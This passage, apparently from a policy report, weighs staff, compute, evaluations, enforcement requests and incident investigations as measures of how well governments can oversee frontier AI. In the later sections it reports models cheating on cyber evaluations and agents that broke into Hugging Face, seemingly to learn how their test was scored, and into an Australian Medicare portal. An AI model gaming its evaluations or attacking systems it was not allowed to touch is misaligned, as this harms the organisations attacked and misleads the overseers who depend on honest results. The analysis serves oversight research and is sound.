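The EU AI Office is harder still to assess, because the published counts cover different groups of people. According to the European Commission's page on the office, it employs more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, in six units, some of which promote innovation or work on AI in health. That figure may be out of date, since the page mentions a political agreement of May 2026 but Transformer had reported the same number in autumn 2025. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of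 European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Both totals could be correct, since an office with more than 140 staff also has more than 125.

By the time enforcement began in August 2026, Politis counted 71 people in two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of the most advanced models. The 36 people in Stan's report work in the unit that evaluates models, which appears to be the safety unit for which Virkkunen had given a figure of over 40. The unit may have lost people, or one count may include managers or assistants whom the other leaves out.

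| Published count | Whom it covers | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125 (European Commission); more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández) | The whole AI Office | How large is the organisation? |
| 71 (Politis) | Regulation and compliance unit, and advanced-model unit | How many people work on applying the AI Act? |
| Over 40 (Pisonero Hernández); 36 (Stan) | The unit that deals with the most advanced models | How many people could examine a frontier model? |
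| About 40 more (Politis) | Posts expected in the two units during 2027 | How much does the Commission plan to grow? |

The safety unit's staff count of 36 is the most useful figure for judging whether the EU can govern frontier AI, although it overstates how many people can run a test. Virkkunen said that a majority of the unit had technical backgrounds, which could mean only about twenty people. The count also leaves out the panel of 60 independent experts that supports the Commission's supervision. Whole-office totals are a poor measure because hiring ten people to promote AI in hospitals would raise them without making it any easier to examine a model.

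Current and future staff numbers are easy to confuse. AP reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people", while Politis reported that about 40 posts would become available only during 2027. Adding both figures to the existing total might count the same posts twice.

The AI Office has also hired more slowly than planned. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* describes an early plan for 140 employees, 60 of whom already worked for the Commission. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. That November, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more. Virkkunen's reply in 2026 put the number of staff at "more than 140", so the office had probably still not reached the roughly 160 planned for the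 end of 2025.

#### Pay and hiring

Transformer's article on the EU office explains much of the delay. The office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very low tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

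UK AISI can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two members of the EU AI Office moved to UK AISI in 2025. US government pay falls between the European salaries and what the companies pay. NIST's budget request puts the cost of an AI research scientist at $144,000 or $169,000, depending on grade, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Equal budgets can therefore pay for very different teams, and headcount doesn't show whether the most capable people are leaving.

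#### How many staff would be enough?

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement it will have to do, and recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. He does not give the workload assumptions behind that number, such as how many models the office would examine each year or how long each examination would take, so an outsider cannot check it. The *whole* AI Office was also meant to reach 160 staff by the end of 2025. A reader who confused the two figures would think that the office had nearly enough people, when the relevant units had 71.

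Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. Those two units would have about 111 people if all 40 planned posts were filled.

### Compute

Compute owned is hardware that a public body controls, whether or not it is in use. Compute reserved is time the body has a right to on someone else's machines, and compute used is what its staff use for tests. UK AISI claims priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute, which is reserved compute because the machines belong to two national programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. The figure is the value of the programmes' compute, so it does not show how many hours the institute may use or how many it used last year.

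A government supercomputer is also of limited help in evaluating some of the most important models. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets evaluators query it over the internet, most of the computation happens on the developer's hardware, so the evaluators need permission to send enough queries and money to pay for them. Government hardware matters much more for open-weight models, which evaluators have to run themselves.

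Official figures for the other two bodies are less detailed. NIST breaks down its requested increase for CAISI by type of spending, including $1.8 million for equipment, but no line is labelled as compute. The Commission's page on the AI Office lists staff, units and tasks but gives no amount of compute.

The amount of compute used in testing deserves more attention than it gets, because it affects test results. In July 2026 UK AISI published *More compute, more capability*, a study of AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. Evaluators normally stop an agent after it has used a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI raised that limit in stages and measured how many more tasks the agents solved.

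Agents solved about 8 per cent of the institute's own short cyber tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. The institute also estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models have an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours, and that with 50 million tokens they have the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

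Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest and hardest ones first. The institute found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's task. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit than older ones. A government that keeps its old limit will therefore underestimate new models by a growing margin and underestimate how quickly they are improving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in cyber ability was about 60 per cent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million.

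UK AISI has an interest in showing that good tests are expensive, but it found the same pattern on public software and mathematics tests, which others can repeat. The institute acknowledges limits to the finding. On a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and extra compute seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The institute has tested the link between human time and tokens only for cyber and software tasks.

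An input such as compute can therefore limit the quality of an output such as an evaluation. Suppose two offices each complete one cyber evaluation of the same model. The first stops at 2.5 million tokens and reports that the model can do two hours of expert work. The second uses 50 million tokens and reports 14 hours. Each office adds one evaluation to its annual total, but a minister who reads only the first report may approve a release that the second would have made her question.

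### A bottleneck model of conversion

Adding up budgets, staff and compute does not give a meaningful total, because an evaluation needs all three at once. A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates the consequences.

An AI office has 40 evaluators, and each evaluation takes 24 person-months. The staff supply 40 × 12 = 480 person-months a year, which is enough for 20 evaluations. The office has £6 million a year for compute and spends £0.5 million on each evaluation, which is enough for 12. Developers give it access to 8 models. The number of evaluations it can complete is the smallest of these limits:

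*E* = min(480 ÷ 24, 6 ÷ 0.5, 8) = min(20, 12, 8) = 8

Doubling the staff raises the staff limit to 40 but leaves *E* at 8. Doubling the compute budget also leaves *E* at 8. The office could lose 24 of its 40 evaluators and still complete 8 evaluations, because 16 people are enough for that many. An analyst who followed headcount would report a collapse in capacity after those losses, or a surge after a hiring campaign, although the number of evaluations would not have changed in either case.

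If developers granted access to 15 models instead of 8, *E* would rise to 12, and compute would then be the limit. The value of an extra pound or employee therefore depends on the office's other inputs, so no single input has a fixed value as an indicator.

Better testing can also reduce the count. If the office takes UK AISI's advice and spends £1 million on compute for each evaluation, *E* falls from 8 to 6 because the office can afford fewer evaluations, but each result becomes more trustworthy. Better methods can recover some of the loss. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running where the result is still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise or stable.

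The model leaves out that real offices can use spare staff to study an AI system in more depth, write software that reduces the labour per test, or persuade a developer to grant access. It also leaves out differences between staff, although one specialist in attacks on power stations may matter more than ten general programmers. These complications make the limits less rigid, but headcount still doesn't measure work done.

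Budgets do not show some of the most important limits on a state's capacity. The Commission's power to demand access to models took effect in August 2026, and this eased the EU AI Office's limit on access without any new money or staff. CAISI's limits tightened that year while its appropriation stayed at $10 million. In April the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. In June the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd cited reports that officials had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

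In its request to Congress, NIST estimates that CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if its budget is increased to $27 million, and four if it is not. The estimate assumes that only resources limit the number of reports. If the centre is still not allowed to publish, it will publish none with either budget.

### When inputs are still informative

Inputs limit how much work an office can do. Ten million dollars would pay for at most 69 AI research scientists at the lower of NIST's two salaries, with nothing left for benefits, compute or other staff. CAISI can't be expected to match the volume of in-depth testing done by an institute with more than 100 technical staff, unless other agencies lend it people. These limits also help in checking claims. If the invented office had staff for only 20 evaluations a year but announced that it had completed 60, it would probably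 have redefined "evaluation". Inputs don't show how much of its capacity an office is using, and outside experts can add to that capacity.

Money is also a sign of commitment, provided that a government has given it. Money spent on an AI office can't be spent on something else, so an approved budget is better evidence of what a government wants than a speech. Proposals are much weaker evidence. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million and then withdrew it, so the amendment committed no money. Commitment to an office may also not extend to all of its work. The Trump administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget in the same year that it stopped the centre from publishing. The request suggests that the administration wanted the tests, but not that it wanted the public to see the results.

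Inputs are most informative when they fall to almost nothing. With two evaluators instead of 40, the invented office could complete only one evaluation a year, however much compute and access it had. Rebuilding would be slow, given how long the EU has taken to fill single posts. But a forecaster who treats expected cuts as completed ones may wrongly conclude that an institution has lost its capacity. In February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to be fired imminently and described the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) as "gutted". Seventeen months later Transformer wrote that the centre was still testing frontier models and that many people thought it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

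## Evaluations completed and rules enforced as indicators

The obvious outputs to count for an AI body are evaluations completed and rules enforced. For example, someone who asked in 2025 whether CAISI was still testing models, rather than how many of its staff expected to lose their jobs, was using an output indicator. Deciding what counts as one completed evaluation or one enforced rule is harder than it looks.

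### What counts as one evaluation

AISI's public list of its work runs from early 2024 to late October 2026 and has no running total of evaluations, so outsiders have to count them. Five of the 2026 posts name the models that the institute set out to test: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (tested together), Kimi K3, and GPT-6 Astra. A sixth reports a test of seven language models on two simulated networks. The total is 6 evaluations if each post counts as one, 13 if each model tested in a post counts as one, and 20 if the seven models are also counted separately on each network. All three totals leave out broader studies, such as one on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

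In its budget request, NIST measures CAISI's output in published reports and forecasts four or eight for 2027. One report can cover several models, so the British and American figures aren't directly comparable.

The most demanding kind of evaluation is a broad test before release. In November and December 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The first was a new version of an existing model, so anyone counting evaluations has to decide whether to treat an upgrade as a new model or a retest. A year later, UK AISI published tests of three Anthropic models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. For one of the three, Opus 4.5, it tested a pre-release snapshot, a copy saved during development. The developer can change the model after the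 snapshot is taken, so the evaluators may have tested something slightly different from what the public gets.

Evaluations also vary in breadth. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, it tested cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. UK AISI's post on GPT-5.5 covers only cyber skills. All five of the institute's 2026 posts on named models concern cyber attacks, so readers of the list cannot tell whether it also tested those models for help with biological weapons. It may well have, since it was already testing models for chemical and biological risks in 2024.

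Each evaluation can also involve more work than before. In September 2024 UK AISI described a common technique of asking a model hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. By 2026 it was testing models in simulated attacks on company networks. A chart of evaluations per year would give both the same weight and so understate how much more work the institute now does.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

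Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run the model, by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the release and four days before the weights were due.

The two institutes used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber attacks, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

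The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this.

Governments could make good use of these results, and a week is fast. But the assessment is much narrower than listing Kimi K3 as "evaluated" would suggest. The institutes called it preliminary and ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than those for other models. The simulated network has no defenders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms.

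Kimi K3 completed the attack in only one of ten attempts, so a less thorough test could easily have missed this capability. If the model's true chance of success is one in ten, and each attempt is independent, three attempts would all fail 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), and ten would all fail 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). An office that stopped after three would probably have reported that the model could not complete the attack. An office with a limit much tighter than the assessment's 100 million tokens per attempt might have reached the same wrong conclusion, but either test would still count as one completed evaluation.

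Both institutes can fairly include the assessment in their own totals, but adding those totals together counts it twice. According to its post on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, UK AISI also intended to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were public, using the tasks it had given those two models. One model could therefore account for three evaluations in the combined total.

### What the count leaves out

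A count of completed evaluations does not measure what share of the models that needed testing were evaluated. Ten evaluations in a year would be excellent coverage if developers released 12 frontier models that year, but poor coverage if they released 60.

It is hard to decide which models to count in the denominator. A list of every general-purpose model would consist mostly of models that don't need an in-depth cyber test. A list of only the two or three best models would miss weaker ones that now have the abilities that worried evaluators a few months earlier. On UK AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, a narrower gap than the six to ten months that the institute measured through most of 2025. It would make more sense to count every model that reaches a fixed level of dangerous ability. But finding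 out whether a model reaches that level requires testing it, so an office that tests few models will also have a short list of models that need testing. A cheap screening test applied to every major release would largely solve this problem.

Timing should be measured separately, for example as the number of days before release that the evaluators reported. For Kimi K3, they reported seven days after the hosted model launched and four days before the planned publication of the weights, so the figure is −7 or +4 depending on which event counts as release. The publication of the weights matters more for safety because a developer can still restrict a hosted model.

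How early evaluators get access often depends on the company. In May 2026, the American broadcaster KFGO reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said OpenAI had offered access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not yet reached that stage. A count of EU evaluations that spring would mostly have measured companies' willingness to grant access. Access "where necessary" became mandatory only in August, according to a statement by Virkkunen reported by Pisonero Hernández.

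A count of completed evaluations also does not distinguish sound tests from unsound ones. In July 2026 UK AISI found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, unless the evaluators read the transcripts and correct for it. An institute that never looked for cheating could finish its evaluations sooner and report a higher total. Evaluations can also cause harm. In one of UK AISI's routine cyber tests, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

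Finally, any public count of evaluations is a lower bound. UK AISI's post on open-weight models cites internal tests from 2025, and nobody outside government knows how many more such tests exist. Public counts are also a poor way to compare bodies, because some publish less of their work than others. Officials reportedly told CAISI in 2026 to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, so it could fall in a ranking by published evaluations even if its ability to test had not changed.

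An institute could close most of these gaps by publishing a short record of each evaluation, listing the model and version, the dates of access and release, the subjects tested, the number of attempts, the token limit, and what the developer changed afterwards. The last item is the hardest to get because UK AISI and CAISI cannot compel a company to disclose it, though the European Commission can at least request it.

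### The AI Office's first requests for information

In August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the EU's AI Office asked what access developers give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv. The office also asked how developers monitor the use of their models after release and how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model.

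Accounts of these requests disagree on basic facts, including the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the office, dates the first requests to 24 August, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman on 26 August as saying that more than 30 companies had already received requests, so the first cannot date from the 29th. The 29th was a Saturday, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, mentions that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. Mondaq's date may come from her post.

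Sources also disagree about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. EU procedure often distinguishes a simple request from one made by formal Commission decision. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request about the AI *systems* that the office supervises directly, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For general-purpose *models*, however, Mondaq says that ignoring a request can itself lead to a fine, with the same maximum as for breaking the Act's other rules for those models. Virkkunen had also said that requests would become mandatory in August. The best reading is that the requests were simple in form but that the Commission could probably fine a company for refusing. Every company replied, so this was not tested.

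An analyst could reasonably count the requests as one enforcement campaign, two sets or more than 30 letters. Mondaq and Nemko Digital both describe two sets. One, on safety and security, went to selected developers of the most advanced models, whose names and number the Commission did not publish. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler instead describes a general request to which the office added further questions for the developers of the most advanced models.

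In DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that by 9 November the Commission had all the replies and was analysing them. Three days earlier, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions prompted by the summer's incidents. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying Euronews, added that the AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. These reports may describe the August requests or a separate step, so it is unclear whether the November questions were the second or the third request to the two companies.

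Public accounts up to early December include no evaluation, and no corrective order or fine against a model developer. In late November, three campaigning organisations and their supporters were still urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with what Uuk summarises as "the full escalation ladder".

### From a conversation to a fine

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out these escalating enforcement steps, which differ greatly in how much they require of the office and the company.

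| Step, from lightest to heaviest | What the office has to do | Public record, August to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Hold informal talks with a developer's staff | Under way since 2025, number unpublished |
| Request for information | Draft questions and study the answers | More than 30 companies in August; further questions to two in November |
| Evaluation of a model | Get access and run technical tests | None reported |
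| Corrective order | Prove a problem and specify a remedy | None reported |
| Fine | Build a case that survives in court | None reported |

The order of the last two is debatable. A corrective order can even require a model's withdrawal from the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a one-off fine. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

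It is safer to report a separate count for each step. Adding the counts together would be a mistake because the steps take very different amounts of work. An office can send 30 letters with a few lawyers and a good template, whereas testing a single frontier model takes engineers, compute and weeks of work. If each step were given a weight, say 1 point for a request and 100 for a fine, the choice of weights would determine the result.

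The heaviest steps are also not always the most effective. If a developer fixes its security after two meetings, the public is as safe as it would be after a fine, and is protected sooner. But the meetings leave no public record. Virkkunen said the office had not sent the August safety questions to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. The office's total could therefore include fewer requests to the companies it had worked with most.

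Anyone counting enforcement actions also has to decide which law each action belongs to. On 2 December, the day an AI Act ban on "nudification" apps took effect, the Commission sent requests for information about such apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it sent them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The same law was the basis for a formal investigation of X over its Grok tool in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Both actions belong in a measure of what the EU does about AI, but neither shows that the AI Office can enforce the rules for frontier models.

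In the United States, state governments rather than CAISI would have to enforce any frontier-AI rules. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were also investigating the summer's incidents (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026), but she did not name them. Such investigations could rest on general consumer or computer-crime laws, so her remark is not evidence that any state has enforced a law on frontier AI.

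### Why a low count is ambiguous

The number of enforcement actions depends on how many violations there are, how likely the regulator is to detect each one, and how likely it is to act on one that it has detected:

actions = violations × chance of detection × chance of acting

In an invented example, a strong regulator faces 4 violations in a year, detects 75 per cent of them and acts on every one it detects. A weak regulator faces 40, detects 10 per cent and acts on 75 per cent of those.

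Strong: 4 × 0.75 × 1 = 3 actions

Weak: 40 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 3 actions

The two have identical records. But the strong regulator has left 1 violation unaddressed and the weak one 37.

Comparing how the regulators handle the cases they know about would help only a little. The strong regulator has acted on three cases out of three and the weak one on three out of four, a difference that a single reluctant official could explain. They differ much more in detection, which outsiders have to measure using information that does not come from the regulator.

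Journalists' discoveries could help estimate a regulator's chance of detecting a violation. Suppose reporters in both countries independently uncover half of all violations. In the first country they find 2, of which the regulator had already found 1.5 on average. In the second they find 20, of which the regulator had already found 2 on average. The share that the regulator had already found estimates its chance of detection, which is 75 per cent in the first country and 10 per cent in the second. This works only if the reporters' discoveries are independent of the regulator's. If both learn of violations mainly from companies' own announcements, the overlap will be large and the estimate will be too high.

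Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. This suggests that detection is well below 100 per cent, but no one can calculate the rate without knowing how many incidents the Commission heard about before the press reported them.

Random inspections would provide better evidence. If an office inspected ten models chosen at random and found violations in four, it could estimate that about 40 per cent of all models break the rules, with a wide margin of error. It could then use that estimate to fill in the number of violations in the formula. Inspecting only suspicious models would not give a reliable estimate, because they are likely to break the rules more often than the rest.

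The chance of detection also varies greatly between rules. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model, and anyone with a web browser can check within a few hours whether it exists. The August requests on copyright went to companies that had not published a summary and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer has protected a model poorly against theft or left out a safety test. The total of more than 30 requests is therefore a useful indicator of the office's ability to enforce duties that anyone can check, but a very poor indicator of whether it would notice a dangerous failure inside a company.

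The office has opened several channels that might improve detection. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on another firm's model can file formal complaints about that firm. The public complaints tool does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, so the office will have to rely mostly on insiders, business customers, its own tests and the press for those models. Publishing the number of reports from each channel, and the share that prove correct, would be useful.

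Even the number of violations can be disputed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases. If it does not, the correct number of fines under the Act for these incidents is zero, however capable the office is.

The three factors in the formula also affect one another, because companies that expect to be caught break fewer rules. If the weak regulator above hires well and raises its chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent, its actions jump from 3 to 40 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 15 in the first year, before companies notice the change. Companies then adapt and violations fall from 40 to 8, so its actions drop to 8 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 3. The regulator is now far more capable, but its count is the same as when it began. Someone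 who read only the annual totals would see a brief success followed by a collapse. Lindvall and Teorell have this situation in mind when they argue that strong states seldom need to punish.

### How much the first months can show

Evaluations have been running long enough to be useful as an output indicator for AI. The British institute was already testing models before their release by February 2024, so it has a record of more than two and a half years. As an indicator, that record is weakened by missing information and an inconsistent unit, and more time will not fix either problem.

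The objection is much stronger for EU enforcement. The Commission gained its powers in August 2026, so its record as of early December covers four months. That record is informative only to the extent that a capable office would have behaved differently from an incapable one in that time.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a capable office has a 5 per cent chance of fining a developer within four months and an incapable one has a 1 per cent chance. An observer who starts at even odds and sees no fine should lower the probability that the office is capable from 50 to 49 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99)), so the absence of fines by December is almost no evidence. If the chances of a fine within three years were 80 and 10 per cent, an empty record after three years would lower the probability to 18 per cent. The drop would be smaller after accounting for deterrence, since a capable office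 might also have fined nobody because developers obeyed the rules.

The requests are somewhat stronger evidence. If a capable office had a 90 per cent chance of sending formal requests in its first month, and an incapable one had a 50 per cent chance because letters are easy to write, then seeing the requests raises the probability that the office is capable from 50 to 64 per cent. The office also reached companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and all of them answered within 11 weeks. That is decent evidence that it can identify the companies it regulates and get a reply. It does not show that the answers were accurate, because companies have good reason to reply politely whether or not they have something to hide.

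Officials also choose the easiest and safest steps first, so the early record is a poor sample of what comes later. A forecaster who extrapolated linearly from autumn 2026 would predict hundreds of requests and no fines by 2030. Virkkunen said that requests always come first and that formal investigations are possible afterwards, so a formal investigation would be more informative than more requests. The Commission now holds written claims from the leading developers about their security and monitoring. If it uses its powers to test a model and finds that one of those claims is false, that single output will be better evidence of its ability than the first 30 requests.

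## Incidents investigated as an indicator

Incidents test a state's capacity more directly than routine work does, because officials cannot put them off until they are ready or swap them for easier cases. The EU's AI Office chose when to send its first requests for information and which questions to ask first, whereas no government chose the day in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders can also often learn when an incident happened, when officials heard about it and when they acted, and can work out the delays from those dates.

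Serious incidents are rare and vary in difficulty. One government may face a minor intrusion and another a major one, so comparing responses is a poor way to rank governments. Incidents are more useful for finding where a response broke down.

### What counts as an investigation

Journalists use the word "investigation" for anything from a senator's letter to a criminal case, so counting investigations requires a stricter definition. Under a reasonable one, the investigator must have legal authority to compel evidence, reach a finding about the cause and publish the result. The finding must also have a consequence, such as a fine, a change in practice or at least a required response to a recommendation.

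A company's report on its own incident does not qualify, even if it is thorough, because the company decides what to examine and what to leave out. A hearing can produce useful admissions without establishing a cause. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that in October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of a breach by their agents. A press statement can at most announce that an investigation has begun.

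Few inquiries into AI incidents meet all four requirements, so recording which ones each inquiry meets is more informative than recording only whether it meets them all.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune.

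The European Commission learned of OpenAI's role from OpenAI. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed them before going public, as had Anthropic, which had just disclosed break-ins by its own models (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Because OpenAI went public in late July, it probably told the Commission within days of finding out. The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe's response had been "silence".

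On 9 October Virkkunen convened the EU's scientific panel on AI to discuss the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office then followed the panel's advice and sent both companies requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission asked follow-up questions on 6 November to find out how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe, because it had received reports from the companies but lacked an overall view. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their security and safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

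In November Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as a possibility, so Punto Informatico goes too far in calling this an investigation. The Commission's authority is also open to challenge. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the AI Act to a model during testing, but the Act would apply once the model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico expects that this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

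It is unclear when any American agency first learned of the attack. The most detailed independent account came from two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment for the work. Their assessment, published on 26 August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that the main aim seemed to be to understand how the test the agents were taking was scored. The assessment thus addresses the cause of the attack, but the researchers depended on OpenAI for access. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been breaking OpenAI's rules since May, and that they did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour.

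An investigator with legal powers could try to answer that last question. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, believes that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. On 9 September he sent the company 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer them and hand over its records on rogue AI activity (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). He complained that the outside researchers had been unable to query the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of its models. OpenAI's spokesman referred both senators to the company's own investigation and report (Business Standard's *Senators from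 both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Van Hollen's request suggests that those agencies still lacked this information two months after the attack.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can compel companies to produce documents. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so it did not start as a response to the incident, though it may now cover it.

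Public accounts up to early December include no findings from the Senate, the FTC or the European Commission on what happened at Hugging Face.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on the morning of 19 June. The government later gave parliament documents that allow a much more exact account than exists for Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges these documents into a timeline.

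OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, having found it in a review of past agent activity that the company began after the Hugging Face attack (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during those 29 days, but the article was compiled partly by machine from other reports. It is not publicly known whether Altman knew of the incident at the time.

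The notification was an email sent at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during their daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

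Services Australia has a cyber security centre that operates around the clock, which an input indicator would have counted as a strength. Its analysts did work on the case overnight once they had it, but nobody had arranged for an email in the public inbox to reach them quickly. The delay was a failure to convert inputs into outputs, and nobody could have predicted it from a budget or a staff list. It also happened outside the AI Safety Institute, which an international comparison would probably have used to represent Australia.

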